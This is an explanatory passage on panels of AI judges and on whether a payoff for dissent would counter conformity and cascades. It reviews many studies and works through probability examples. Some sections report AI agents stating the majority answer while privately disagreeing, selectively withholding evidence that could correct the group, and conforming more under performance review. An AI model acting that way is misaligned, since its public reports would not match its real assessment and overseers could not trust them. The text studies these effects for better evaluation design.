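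The song experiment differs from a judging panel in several ways. Taste has no correct answer, so divergence shows that the crowd's choice changed but not that it got worse. The agents in each population used the same model and differed only in their personas, and none was offered a payoff. They could also recommend only the songs they had chosen to read, so popularity affected which songs they read as well as what they thought of them, whereas a judge on a panel always reads the answer. When agents could read 12 songs instead of four, mean divergence with ordered lists fell from 1.19 to 0.75.

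### Copies of one model paid to differ

The Minority Game is the closest thing to a flat bonus in a population of language models. An odd number of players choose between two sides at the same time, and those on the less crowded side win. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, had 11 agents play it repeatedly. Each agent gained a point for being in the minority and lost one otherwise. Before choosing, it saw which side had won each of the last three rounds.

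Players who flipped coins would lose about 0.25 points each per round, because the majority loses every round. Eleven copies of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite lost 0.26. Eleven copies of the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 0.40, so nearly eight of the 11 were on the losing side in an average round. The Pro copies crowded together more than coin flippers would have, even though they were promised a reward for being different. In groups that mixed the two models, Chong and colleagues also gave every agent a private random number, but few choices followed it and the stronger model gained no advantage. This was a small pilot, and the result for 11 copies of Pro comes from only two runs.

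Experiments with pairs of agents had similar results. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reports that two copies of a model rewarded for giving different answers still gave the same one 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) also found that copies tend to make the same choice when they need to differ. It suggests that this happens because they have the same information and reason in the same way, so nothing leads them to choose differently.

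Judges who vote in turn mostly avoid this problem, because each can see which side is smaller. The problem returns if they revise their verdicts in rounds. Suppose nine copies of one model split six to three and then all revise at once, with a flat bonus for dissent large enough to outweigh accuracy. The six switch and the three stay, so the panel becomes unanimous for the former minority verdict.

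### Why a test at one size may not carry over

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studied how the number of agents changes what a group settles on. It used a naming game, in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't, so the game rewards agreement, whereas a dissent bonus rewards disagreement. Each agent remembers its last five encounters.

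A single GPT-4o agent had no initial preference between one pair of words, but larger groups were more likely to settle on one of them in particular. Groups of three chose it 59.9% of the time, groups of ten 72.0%, groups of 100 98.1% and groups of 1,000 practically always. A lucky early lead can decide the outcome in a small group, but luck averages out in larger groups, where slight tendencies in how the agents respond to their memories determine the result. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. In one case, a single Llama 3.1 agent favored one word, but groups of six or more favored the other.

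De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia also found that a visible majority generally influences agents less as groups grow. They estimated that groups become unlikely to reach full agreement beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and about 80 for GPT-4o. Most judging panels are far smaller, but a developer who finds a payoff that works for five judges should still retest it before using it with nine.

### Predicting a panel from one judge

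A developer can ask a language model the same question hundreds of times, each time with no memory of the last. The developer can therefore measure how one agent responds to every state of the group and then calculate what the group will do.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, did this for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. Their agents repeatedly revised their opinions after seeing everyone else's. If m is the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, an agent's chance of choosing the first was close to

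½ × [1 + tanh(β(m + h))].

Here β is the pull of the majority and h is the model's own leaning. When β is above 1 and h is small enough, a group that starts on the side its members disfavor can stay there. The formula correctly identified which opinion pairs this happened for. More than 60% of the pairs were at risk with Gemma 3 27B, and about 30% with GPT-5 mini.

The same formula suggests how much a payoff would have to change agents' behavior to end a wrong majority. Suppose that β is 2 and that each agent in a large group picks the right answer two times in three when the others are evenly split. A wrong majority of about 95% can then sustain itself. If a payoff lowered β to 1.7 without changing the two-in-three figure, that majority would eventually collapse, though each agent would behave only slightly differently. An agent with no leaning of its own would join a 75% majority 85% of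 the time instead of 88%. Near such a tipping point, a payoff that barely alters individual verdicts could end a wrong majority, although a panel that votes only once has less time to benefit.

Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, showed that such predictions can fail if the measurement leaves out part of what an agent sees. Their agents decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. The probability that an agent shared the post was at most 1% when 2 of 10 accounts had shared it, but between 20% and 94%, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. A response curve based only on the percentage mispredicted how far posts spread in networks of 1,000 agents. Measuring the response to each combination of the number of sharers and the number of accounts followed gave predictions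 that closely matched the full simulations.

For a judging panel, the corresponding measurement is how often one judge gives the correct verdict after each possible count of earlier verdicts. The figures below are invented, for one case and a panel of three:

| Earlier verdicts | Correct verdicts, no payoff | Correct verdicts, with payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 67% |
| One correct | 80% | 70% |
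| One wrong | 50% | 65% |
| Two correct | 95% | 85% |
| One of each | 67% | 67% |
| Two wrong | 25% | 45% |

Without the payoff, the first two judges are both right with probability 2/3 × 0.80, or 53.3%. They disagree 30% of the time, and the third judge then casts the deciding vote, which is right two times in three. The majority is therefore right 73.3% of the time. By repeating these steps with the payoff, the developer can calculate, without running a panel, that majority accuracy rises to 74.4% while individual accuracy falls from 70.5% to 69.2%.

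Judges on a panel of nine can see 45 different counts, including the empty one. At 200 queries per count, the number Baumann and Starnini used, a full table takes 9,000 queries for one case. Running 1,000 complete panels takes the same number, so the table saves no queries if the developer is considering only one design. But the same table also covers every smaller panel and any arrangement in which some judges vote without seeing the count. Adding a second table for another model covers all 512 ways of filling the nine seats from the two models.

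Ruling out a bad payoff takes even fewer queries. The developer can first query a judge that sees two matching wrong verdicts, and then one that sees two matching correct verdicts. A payoff is too weak if it doesn't make the judge reject the wrong verdicts more often. If the judge rejects the correct verdicts just as often as the wrong ones, it is dissenting to earn the payoff, not because the verdicts are wrong. This test takes 400 queries per case for each payoff, plus 400 without a payoff for comparison.

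The calculation has to be done separately for each case before the results are averaged. In Baumann and Starnini's experiment, an agent with one sharer among three contacts shared a post about gun rights 82% of the time, but shared each of the other three posts no more than 23% of the time. Judges' accuracy would probably vary from case to case as well. Suppose that blind judges are right 90% of the time on half the cases and 40% of the time on the rest. A majority of nine such judges would be right in about 63% of cases, but applying their average accuracy of 65% to every case would give 83%.

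Baumann and Starnini tested one small model, Mistral 7B, on four posts, and their agents saw nothing of their peers except the count. If judges also pass on their reasons, two panels with the same count can give the next judge very different reasons, so a table of counts will no longer predict its verdict.

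## AI judges shown earlier scores and verdicts

Several experiments have measured how seeing earlier judges' conclusions affects AI judges' verdicts. Unlike the song preferences in Music Lab, which have no right answer, these verdicts can be wrong.

### A failing score left in the prompt

People's estimates tend to be pulled toward a number they saw earlier, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In the classic demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the UN. People estimated 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

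Kapetanovic and colleagues tested whether an earlier judge's score has a similar effect on AI judges. They set 20 tasks, five each in summarization, code review, creative writing and factual questions, and had GPT-5.2 write one competent but unexceptional answer to each. Eight models then scored the answers from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In the first version, the judge saw only the task, the answer and the grading criteria. The second added that the answer was a revision. The third also gave the attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers drew at random from 0 to 3.99. The earlier score was therefore unrelated to the answer's quality and always a fail, as it would be in a system that sends only failed answers back for revision.

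The table compares the third version with the first, across about 185,000 usable evaluations.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in share of answers passed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
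| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The two increases in the last column could easily be due to chance. The Llama, Qwen and Gemma models date from 2024 and the top three from 2025, so the newer models in this group were no more resistant than the older ones. Scores fell least on code review, by 0.05 on average, compared with about 0.3 on the other kinds of task.

The judges were not simply averaging the earlier score with their own. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1's average score was 5.00 when it saw no earlier score and 4.36 when it saw one, and the average was almost the same whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. But on a summarization task, each extra point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's score by about 0.27. Judges were shown the attempt number only alongside an earlier score, so it may also explain some of the overall drop.

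Nobody told the judges that the earlier scores were random. A judge who believes a colleague gave an answer 2 out of 5 has some reason to look harder for faults, so moving towards that score isn't necessarily poor reasoning. It becomes a problem if the developer then treats the two scores as independent opinions.

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two simple countermeasures with GPT-4.1 on the summarization task. Without either, the earlier score lowered the judge's own by 0.43. Asking the judge to work through the criteria one at a time increased the drop to 0.63. Telling it to disregard earlier scores left the drop about the same, at 0.46.

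They then used 441 cases that people had already labeled as compliant, drifting or prohibited, from a company's system for checking messaging campaigns. An older classifier had mislabeled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 labeled 21.6% of these correctly when working alone, but only 11.3% when it saw the classifier's wrong label. For each of the other 219 cases, the researchers made up a wrong label. Seeing it lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%, and GPT-4.1 switched to the wrong label shown in 17 of the 167 cases it had labeled correctly alone.

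The warning worked better on those 219 cases. With it, GPT-4.1 was right 74.4% of the time whether or not it saw a wrong label. Step-by-step reasoning again didn't help much, and a wrong label still lowered accuracy from 68.0% to 62.6%. A warning that works for one task may not work for another, even with the same model.

All the earlier labels in this experiment were wrong, so the harm looks greater than it would be in practice. The old classifier was right about half the time, and its correct labels would probably have helped. But the wrong labels matter most for a payoff for dissent, which is meant to break up wrong majorities. Such a payoff requires showing judges the earlier verdicts. If that lowers accuracy by eight points when the verdicts are wrong, the payoff has to raise it by more than eight points in those cases to produce a net gain.

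### Four agents that almost never disagree

The anchoring experiment stopped at the second judge. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied a longer chain in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*. Four copies of a model, acting as a consumer advocate, a data scientist, a regulator and a risk manager, judged 5,760 invented loan applications. They decided on each application one at a time, after reading it and the decisions, confidence levels and reasons of the copies before them. The last copy's decision was final.

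According to Bajaj and colleagues, agents based on a small model agreed with each other about 90% of the time and corrected about 20% of errors. Agents based on models with 70 billion or more parameters agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected less than 0.1% of errors. The researchers call the larger models' result a near-total collapse of deliberation, in which the first decision passes unchanged down the chain.

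Agreement can also be justified, since four copies of one model that read the same application might reach the same decision separately. Bajaj and colleagues define a cascade as a case in which the earlier agents' positions predict the final decision better than the application does. They don't report that comparison, and it wouldn't show whether the agents influenced each other. If the agents would all have agreed without any contact, the first decision would still predict the last one almost perfectly. To measure influence, we would need to know how often the agents agree when they decide separately. Bajaj and colleagues ran a version with separate decisions, but they give only its approval rates.

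The error-correction figure adds little, because agents that disagree in fewer than one case in a thousand have almost no chance to correct each other. The paper also leaves unclear what counted as an error. It mentions risk labels from a fixed scoring formula, but according to an appendix, the aim was not to establish a correct lending rule.

Their results on the order of the agents are much stronger evidence. With Llama 3.1 70B, the approval rate ranged from 71.5% to 93.2% depending on the order in which the four roles took their turns. Qwen 2.5 72B had almost the same range. A range of 21.7 points means that the agents must have influenced each other. (The main text gives the range as 14 points, which leads to the same conclusion.) A smaller order effect might not prove influence, because the last agent decides, and a risk manager would probably approve fewer loans than a consumer advocate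 even if they never communicated. But if the four agents had ignored each other and still agreed 99.9% of the time, their approval rates could have differed by at most 0.1 points, so changing the order could hardly have changed the result. The first agent mattered most, with approvals lowest when the risk manager began and highest when the data scientist did.

The range means that at least 21.7% of the applications received opposite decisions in the most and least generous orders. If each application has one right decision, the error rate in at least one of those orders was nearly 11% or higher. But some of the difference may come from different levels of caution, and how cautious a lender should be is a question of priorities that may have no single right answer.

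So later agents followed earlier ones, but the evidence doesn't show how often they gave up a decision they would have made alone. To test this directly, researchers could take applications that the risk manager rejects alone, place the risk manager after an agent that approved them, and count how often it switches. It is also unclear whether larger models are worse. They agreed more within each chain, but their approval rates depended less on the order than those of the small model, Llama 3.2 3B, which varied by 59 points.

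All of these models date from 2024, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest, but one result may still matter for payoffs. When an earlier agent described a risk as "slightly elevated but acceptable", later risk managers rejected 23% more applications than when it gave the same facts in neutral language. A bonus based on the count of verdicts does not counter influence from the wording of reasons.

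When the agents decided separately, a fifth copy of the model read their reports and made the final decision. With Llama 3.1 70B, this removed the order effect and left the approval rate almost unchanged, at 81.7% compared with an average of 83.1% for the chains. With Llama 3.2 3B, the fifth copy approved 98.3% of applications, including about 95% of those from people with low credit scores. A simple majority vote would not depend on a fifth agent's judgment.

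### One visible dissenter

A bonus for dissent can influence later judges directly, and it may also influence them by leading an earlier judge to dissent where they can see it. If one visible dissent were enough to stop the others from following earlier verdicts, even a bonus that persuaded only one judge could be worth paying.

A single dissenter makes people much less likely to go along with a group's wrong answer. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people had to say which of three lines matched another in length, after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. They went along with the group about 32% of the time. When one actor gave the right answer, this fell to about 5.5%.

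In the first large test with language models, two models surprisingly made more errors when one peer broke from a wrong majority and gave the right answer. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduced BenchForm, a set of 3,299 reasoning questions that a model answers after seeing the answers of six scripted peers. In one version, the peers answered several earlier questions correctly and then all gave the same wrong answer to the next. Qwen2 72B got wrong about 30% of the questions it had answered correctly alone. When one of the six peers gave the right answer, the error rate rose to about 40%. For Llama 3.1 405B, it rose from 15% to 30%.

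The dissenter's record probably explains much of this. In Weng and colleagues' setup, the peer that gave the right answer at the end had been wrong in every earlier round. The other five had always been right, so the model had good reason to side with them. Not every model reacted this way, as GPT-4o's rate fell from 37.9% to 17.3% when three of the six peers gave the right answer. These are all older models, and BenchForm is now most useful as an early warning that Asch's result might not carry over.

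*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) left out the peers' records. The study tested 12 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, most of them also from 2024, on nine kinds of task. It counted only questions that a model had answered correctly alone. The model then saw seven peers' answers as single letters, without reasons. When all seven peers gave the same wrong answer, the models adopted it 13.3% of the time on average. When one of the seven gave the right answer, the models adopted the wrong answer 14.1% of the time, a difference that chance could easily explain.

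That average combines different results for smaller and larger models. Soffer and colleagues measured size by the number of parameters. The table shows how often models gave up a right answer for the wrong one.

| Peers wrong, peers right | Up to 4 billion | 7 to 14 billion | 27 billion or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 0 | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| 6, 1 | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| 5, 2 | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
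| 4, 3 | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 3, 4 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

The large models conformed slightly less with one dissenter and less still with each additional one. The other models gave up the wrong answer mainly when its majority was narrow. In a way, their response to a single dissenter is more logical than that of Asch's participants, who were probably responding to the social pressure of standing alone. If each answer is a separate piece of evidence, a six-to-one split still heavily favors the majority.

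A bonus that gets one judge to dissent would therefore have little effect on the judges that follow. With the medium-sized models, it might even make the next judge three points more likely to abandon a right answer. It would take three or four dissenters out of seven to make a large difference. Asking the models to reason before answering helped more than adding a dissenter. Reasoning cut conformity to a unanimous wrong majority from 13.3% to 6.7%, and adding a dissenter then lowered conformity only to 6.0%.

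Earlier studies also found conflicting effects of dissenters on conformity. Soffer and colleagues cite one in which a few correct peers reduced conformity on visual tasks, and another in which a single correct peer increased it for most models on multiple-choice questions.

A correct dissenter can increase conformity when it is labeled as an outsider. Soffer and colleagues also told the models that they and their peers belonged to groups, such as Blue and Green, AI and human, or different model families. When the wrong majority came from the model's own group, conformity averaged 16.7%. A correct dissenter from the same group left it almost unchanged at 16.4%, but one from the other group raised it to 21.4%. When the wrong majority came from the other group, conformity was 7.6%, and a correct dissenter from the model's own group lowered it to 5.2%. The effect was largest for safety credentials.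 Models described as having a credential followed a wrong majority of peers with the same credential 23.5% of the time, and 35.8% of the time when the correct dissenter lacked it.

Reasoning removed most of these effects. Still, a developer whose panel mixes models from several companies has good reason to leave out the models' names, because a correct verdict from an outsider could otherwise strengthen a mistaken majority.

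A flat bonus would also produce dissenters when the majority is right. In the test by Soffer and colleagues, a wrong minority did little harm. When three peers were wrong and four were right, no size group gave up a right answer more than 3.5% of the time on average. Weng and colleagues also measured how often models gave up right answers when one peer dissented from a correct majority. However, the members of that majority had all been wrong in the earlier rounds, so the result may not apply to a panel without that history.

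Soffer and colleagues measured far less conformity than the near-total agreement in the loan chain. Their models saw only answer letters, and only on questions they could answer alone, while the loan agents read each other's reasons and decided cases that may have had no clear answer. Difficulty probably explains part of the gap, because each model in the Soffer study conformed most on the tasks that other models found hardest.

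### Discussion compared with separate grading

If judges influence each other this much, a panel that discusses a case might do worse than one that votes separately. But discussion can also help if one judge points out something the others missed.

In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) had a panel of three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat decide whether a source text supported a claim. One copy played a skeptic, one an advocate and one a domain expert. Each gave a verdict alone, then read the others' arguments and could revise its verdict. A fixed rule combined the final verdicts, mostly by majority. Ji compared the panel with a single judge, GPT-5 mini, on six sets of claims.

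| Test set | Single judge | Panel | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | 76.8% | 85.3% | +8.5 | +4.5 to +12.4 |
| Composed | 48.5% | 50.5% | +2.0 | +0.8 to +3.5 |
| RAGTruth | 63.8% | 65.8% | +2.0 | −0.2 to +4.2 |
| HaluEval | 82.4% | 82.9% | +0.5 | −1.9 to +2.9 |
| WiCE | 82.8% | 80.9% | −2.0 | −3.9 to 0.0 |
| SciFact | 81.3% | 76.9% | −4.4 | −6.9 to −2.0 |

Only the first two gains are statistically reliable, and the second, on Composed, means little. Half of the Composed claims have enough support, so a judge could score 50% by rejecting everything, and both systems came close to doing that. The gain on VitaminC may come from the model rather than the discussion, since the panel and the single judge used different models. When Ji replaced GPT-5 mini with a reasoning model, that gain became a small loss.

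One of Ji's tests did keep the model the same. On WiCE, the panel was right 83.6% of the time when its members could see the previous round of discussion and 78.8% when they couldn't. This is the best evidence here for letting judges talk, although the single GPT-5 mini scored 82.8% on the same claims. The second round usually added little new, and the first speaker tended to pull the panel towards the view its role favored. On SciFact, accuracy ranged from 73.2% to 81.2% depending on the speaking order.

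*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* also compares discussion with a single judge based on the same model. It measures inconsistency, which is how often a judge's preference between two answers changes when their order is reversed. A single Qwen3 4B judge was inconsistent on 12.9% of easy pairs and 38.6% of hard ones. When several copies discussed each pair in ChatEval, these figures rose to 33.4% and 65.1%. With the larger Qwen3 30B, discussion raised inconsistency on easy pairs from 18.0% to 26.1% but lowered it on hard pairs from 64.9% to 51.8%.

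Separate voting did better by the same measure. In two panels, three different models scored answers independently, and the panels were 2% to 13% less inconsistent than their best members. A consistent panel can still be wrong, but across 13 models, the less inconsistent ones also tended to make fewer errors against human labels.

*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) measured accuracy directly, both for panels that voted separately and for panels that discussed their verdicts. The judges were small models, with at most 14 billion parameters, that decided whether a solution was correct after seeing the reference answer. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, and a majority vote of three separate judges improved on that by only 0.06 percentage points. In the discussion panels, three judges gave verdicts, criticized each other's reasoning and revised for up to five rounds.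 Discussion lowered accuracy in every configuration, whether the three judges were different models or copies of one.

The gain from separate votes is tiny, far below what the jury theorem predicts for independent judges. This is presumably because judges can make the same mistakes even when they never see each other's votes, as Kohli found with a panel of nine.

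## Language models told to dissent or promised a payoff

A developer can apply a payoff for dissent to language models in three ways. The first is to describe the payoff in the prompt, where it is only a promise, since nobody pays the model anything. The second is to use it as a reward in training, which makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer that earned more. The third is to change the panel rather than the models, by giving extra weight to judges whose dissents have proved right or by replacing the others.

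No published experiment appears to have offered AI judges a bonus for the less popular verdict in any of these ways. The closest is still the Minority Game that Chong and colleagues ran, in which neither side was correct. The agents in that game may not have been responding to the crowd, because Chong and colleagues found that a shared rule that ignores the crowd reproduces the stronger model's losses. Other experiments have promised models a payoff for being right, asked them to dissent without offering a payoff, or trained them among misleading peers.

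### A promised payoff for being right

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, had groups of three models answer questions, read each other's answers and reasons, and revise twice. They combined GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B in ten ways. The questions tested common sense (CommonsenseQA), knowledge of 57 academic and professional subjects (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

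Discussion often lowered accuracy even without a payoff. On CommonsenseQA, the majority answer was less accurate after discussion than before it in all ten groups, by 0.8 to 8 percentage points. On MMLU, the accuracy of a group of one Llama and two Mistrals fell from 40% to 28%. GSM8K was the only benchmark where most groups improved. Models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, and they were most likely to do so when no other agent agreed with them.

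Wynn and colleagues then borrowed an idea from political surveys, where paying people for correct answers makes their answers to factual questions less partisan. They told each model that it would receive a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and that its goal was to maximize its total payoff. Switches from right to wrong answers did not fall significantly, and in many cases they rose.

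This is weaker evidence against prompted payoffs than it may seem, because the ordinary prompt already asked for the most accurate answer possible, so the payoff added no new incentive. Judges in the basic cascade model earn 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and they still copy. The prompt could have helped only if the models were giving up answers they still rated as correct in order to be agreeable. A truth-contingent bonus, by contrast, changes which answer earns more on average. The traders in Hansen and Lee's game ignored the size of the stakes but responded to the price, so a model may also respond to a difference in average earnings when the prompt states it in numbers.

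The payoff prompt also left out the ordinary prompt's instruction to use the other agents' reasoning as additional advice, so the payoff was not the only change. All three models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Silent disagreement and real changes of mind

When a judge agrees with the crowd, it may have changed its mind, or it may still reject the crowd's verdict in private. A bonus can more easily produce dissent in the second case. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the two cases in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* by asking each agent for a public answer and, in a separate query, for an answer that nobody else would see.

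Their theory describes a group that discusses a question over several rounds. An agent whose private answer differs from the majority's withholds it with probability c and states the majority's answer instead. An agent that withholds its answer then adopts the majority's as its own with probability a, the internalization rate. An agent that speaks up may reconsider when others disagree, and its dissent may make them reconsider too.

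Suppose that nearly everyone is wrong and only a few agents are privately right. For each right agent, the group loses c × a right answers on average through silence. Each right agent that speaks up wins over some of the others but may also be talked out of its own answer. The difference between these two effects is γ, the net correction rate. The right minority grows if (1 − c)γ is greater than c × a, or in other words if c is below a critical rate:

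c* = γ/(γ + a).

For example, suppose an agent facing unanimous opposition always reconsiders, and reconsidering leads to the right answer 80% of the time. Each agent that speaks up wins over 0.8 others on average and has a 0.2 chance of losing its own right answer, so γ is 0.6. If a is 0.5, c* is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. If agents withhold their answers 40% of the time, then for every 100 who are privately right, the group loses 20 right answers because agents stay silent and gains a net 36 because others speak up. If they withhold 70% of the time, the group loses 35 and gains 18, so the right answer eventually disappears.

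A payoff for speaking up would lower c but might not change a or γ. If agents always adopted what they said and γ were only 0.2, c* would be 1/6, so more than five in six would have to speak up before the group could recover.

Mansuri and colleagues tested the theory with nine models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In the main task, five copies of a model formed a hiring panel that had to choose the candidate with more positive findings. The briefing they all read favored the weaker candidate, and the evidence for the stronger one was spread across their private notes. In each of three rounds, each copy made a public recommendation and could reveal one of its notes.

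One instruction told some panels to be honest even if that meant contradicting everyone else, and added, "A lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement." This comes close to offering a bonus for correct dissent, although it named no amount and nobody kept score. Another instruction told other panels that contradicting the group was costly and that they would be evaluated on team cohesion as well as correctness. The honesty instruction reduced withholding and increased the accuracy gained from discussion, while the cohesion instruction increased withholding and made panels fail more often. Across four sets of tasks, the choice of instruction affected withholding about as much as the choice of task. The honesty instruction both asked for candor and put a value on correct dissent, so the results don't show which part mattered.

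Mansuri and colleagues tested whether withholding itself caused the harm by controlling what four of the models said in public. When they replaced every public answer with the majority's, which sets c to 1, the gain from discussion nearly vanished. When they instead replaced each public answer with the agent's private one, which sets c to 0, the gain rose only for GPT-4o mini. The other three models were already giving their private answers in public.

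A bonus might still work for those three models, since it can also lead a judge that believes the crowd to report its own evidence. But doing so is harder for a judge than reporting a disagreement it still has.

Mansuri and colleagues tested six models with reasoning on, their normal setting, and with it off or, for Gemini, at its lowest level. With reasoning on, all six models had a lower net correction rate and gained less from discussion, while internalization was as high or higher. Reasoning had no consistent effect on withholding. Reasoning models tended to reveal the notes that supported their own answer and withhold those that could have corrected the group. GPT-4o mini, a weaker model, shared more of the decisive evidence and so gained more from discussion.

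Soffer and colleagues found that reasoning roughly halved conformity, but they counted only questions that the model could answer correctly on its own. On the hiring panel, most agents' own evidence favored the wrong candidate, so careful reasoning from it leads to the wrong answer. An agent with better evidence also has some reason to doubt its answer when the other four disagree.

The measure of withholding is also broader than its name suggests, because it includes rounds in which the agent's private answer moved to the majority too, perhaps in response to new evidence from a colleague. In most of the rounds that counted as withholding by reasoning models, the shared evidence supported the majority. The theory also underestimated how often groups recovered from a wrong start, because it leaves out the sharing of evidence. AI judges who all read the same answer have no private notes to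 reveal, so they would probably benefit less from sharing evidence.

### Named votes, secret votes and performance reviews

People conform more when others can see how they vote. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) tested six models for this effect in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*. They prompted each model to vote on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. They assigned it a preference for one fruit, told it that several colleagues preferred the other, and said either that the ballot was secret or that everyone would see its name and vote.

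Four of the six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 70B) switched to their colleagues' choice more often when the vote was public. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the public vote, but it conformed much more when the prompt added that the vote would count in its performance review. That addition increased conformity in every model except Llama 3.1 8B, which didn't conform under any condition.

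A bonus, like the performance review, is a kind of evaluation. The prompt didn't say what the review would reward, and the models moved towards the group. A developer who tells judges that their verdicts will earn a score should therefore say exactly what earns it. A vague promise might make the judges more conformist, which may be one reason switches to wrong answers sometimes rose in the experiment by Wynn and colleagues.

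The fruit vote has no correct answer, and the model took its preference from the prompt instead of forming one by reading a case. Bito and colleagues also set most of the models to respond almost identically to the same prompt, so the 120 repetitions per condition add less evidence than 120 independent trials would, and the results may depend heavily on the prompt's exact wording.

Still, a developer can easily promise judges a secret vote, and can make the promise true by hiding each verdict from the rest of the panel. Secrecy alone would probably change little for models like the three whose public answers already matched their private ones.

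### Critics who object because it is their job

*When AIs Judge AIs* describes two evaluation systems that guarantee dissent by assigning an agent to criticize the proposed score. In DEBATE, one agent proposes a score, a second plays devil's advocate and looks for faults in it, and a third coordinates the exchange. CourtEval works like a trial, in which a grader gives a score, a critic attacks it, a defender replies, and the grader revises the score. Both systems outperformed earlier AI evaluators on SummEval and Topical-Chat, which compare automatic scores with human ratings of summaries and conversations.

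ChatEval gives its agents different personas instead of a standing instruction to object. *ChatEval* (2023) reports closer agreement with human preferences, and the survey puts the improvement over a single agent at roughly 10% to 16% in correlation with human ratings. The benefit shrank when all the agents had the same persona. However, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* later found that ChatEval made a small Qwen model much less consistent than a single judge.

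These comparisons show that the whole system can beat a single judge, but they don't isolate the value of dissent, because the extra agents also add computation and a second look at the text. A fairer test would replace the critic with a neutral reviewer that makes the same number of calls, and compare both systems against human ratings.

An assigned objection is also weaker evidence than a sincere one. Suppose the odds are 4 to 1 that an answer is correct. If an independent judge who is right two times in three sincerely says "incorrect", the odds fall to 2 to 1. If a critic says "incorrect" because it was instructed to, the odds should stay at 4 to 1, since the critic would have objected to any answer. Only the content of the objection can change them, for example by pointing to an arithmetic error that the judge can check. A flat bonus large enough to make every judge dissent also makes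 the fact of an objection uninformative, and those objections are then counted as votes.

Most assigned critics have no vote. In the essay-scoring system *MADRAG* (2026), the skeptic may list only weaknesses and may not suggest a score. *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026) uses a similar skeptic, which also reads and challenges an advocate's case for the essay. The panel Ji tested gave its skeptic a vote and a veto, but the rules counted majorities first, so the veto had no effect if the other two judges accepted a claim.

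People often make poor devil's advocates. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that they may struggle to argue for points they don't believe and that their objections can be superficial. Language models can usually argue either side fluently. This makes them useful critics, but it also means that their objections to a good answer may sound convincing.

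*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) proposes a safeguard for judging code. An examiner first lists facts about the code without rating it. An advocate and a challenger then argue for and against the code, citing that list. The judge must check the challenger's findings against the list before accepting them, and must set aside speculative criticisms that the advocate has rebutted, for instance by showing that tests cover the problem. Because the challenger is assigned to object, its decision to object isn't evidence against the code, but this check lets the judge weigh the evidence it cites.

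### Training models among misleading peers

A reward in training doesn't depend on how a model responds to a promised payoff. Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, tested a training reward for correct answers rather than for dissent. They used reinforcement learning to train five Qwen and Llama models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. Each model generated eight responses to a question, and the training made the better-rewarded ones more likely.

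Song and colleagues built a benchmark called KAIROS to test the models. A model first answers each question alone. It then sees the question again, along with the answers of three to six scripted peers and a history of how often those peers agreed with it before. The peers may repeat the model's own answer or contradict it. A contradicting peer gives a wrong answer if the model was right, and either the right answer or a different wrong one if the model was wrong.

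The table averages the published results over the five models. The last column is the number of right answers lost to peer influence minus the number of wrong ones corrected, per 100 questions.

| Training | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with peers | Net right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 51% | 4 |
| Imitation of correct answers | 53% | 44% | 9 |
| Reinforcement learning for correct answers | 66% | 61% | 5 |

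Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by about ten points both among peers and alone, so the models became better at answering questions but no better, on balance, at dealing with their peers. Song and colleagues state in their abstract that the best-performing training made models less robust to peers, but in an appendix they report a slightly smaller relative drop than before training. Part of this inconsistency may come from one table, which lists untrained Llama 3.1 8B at 53.5% accuracy on reasoning questions, although its scores on the three component tests average 40.0%. The figures above use 40.0%.

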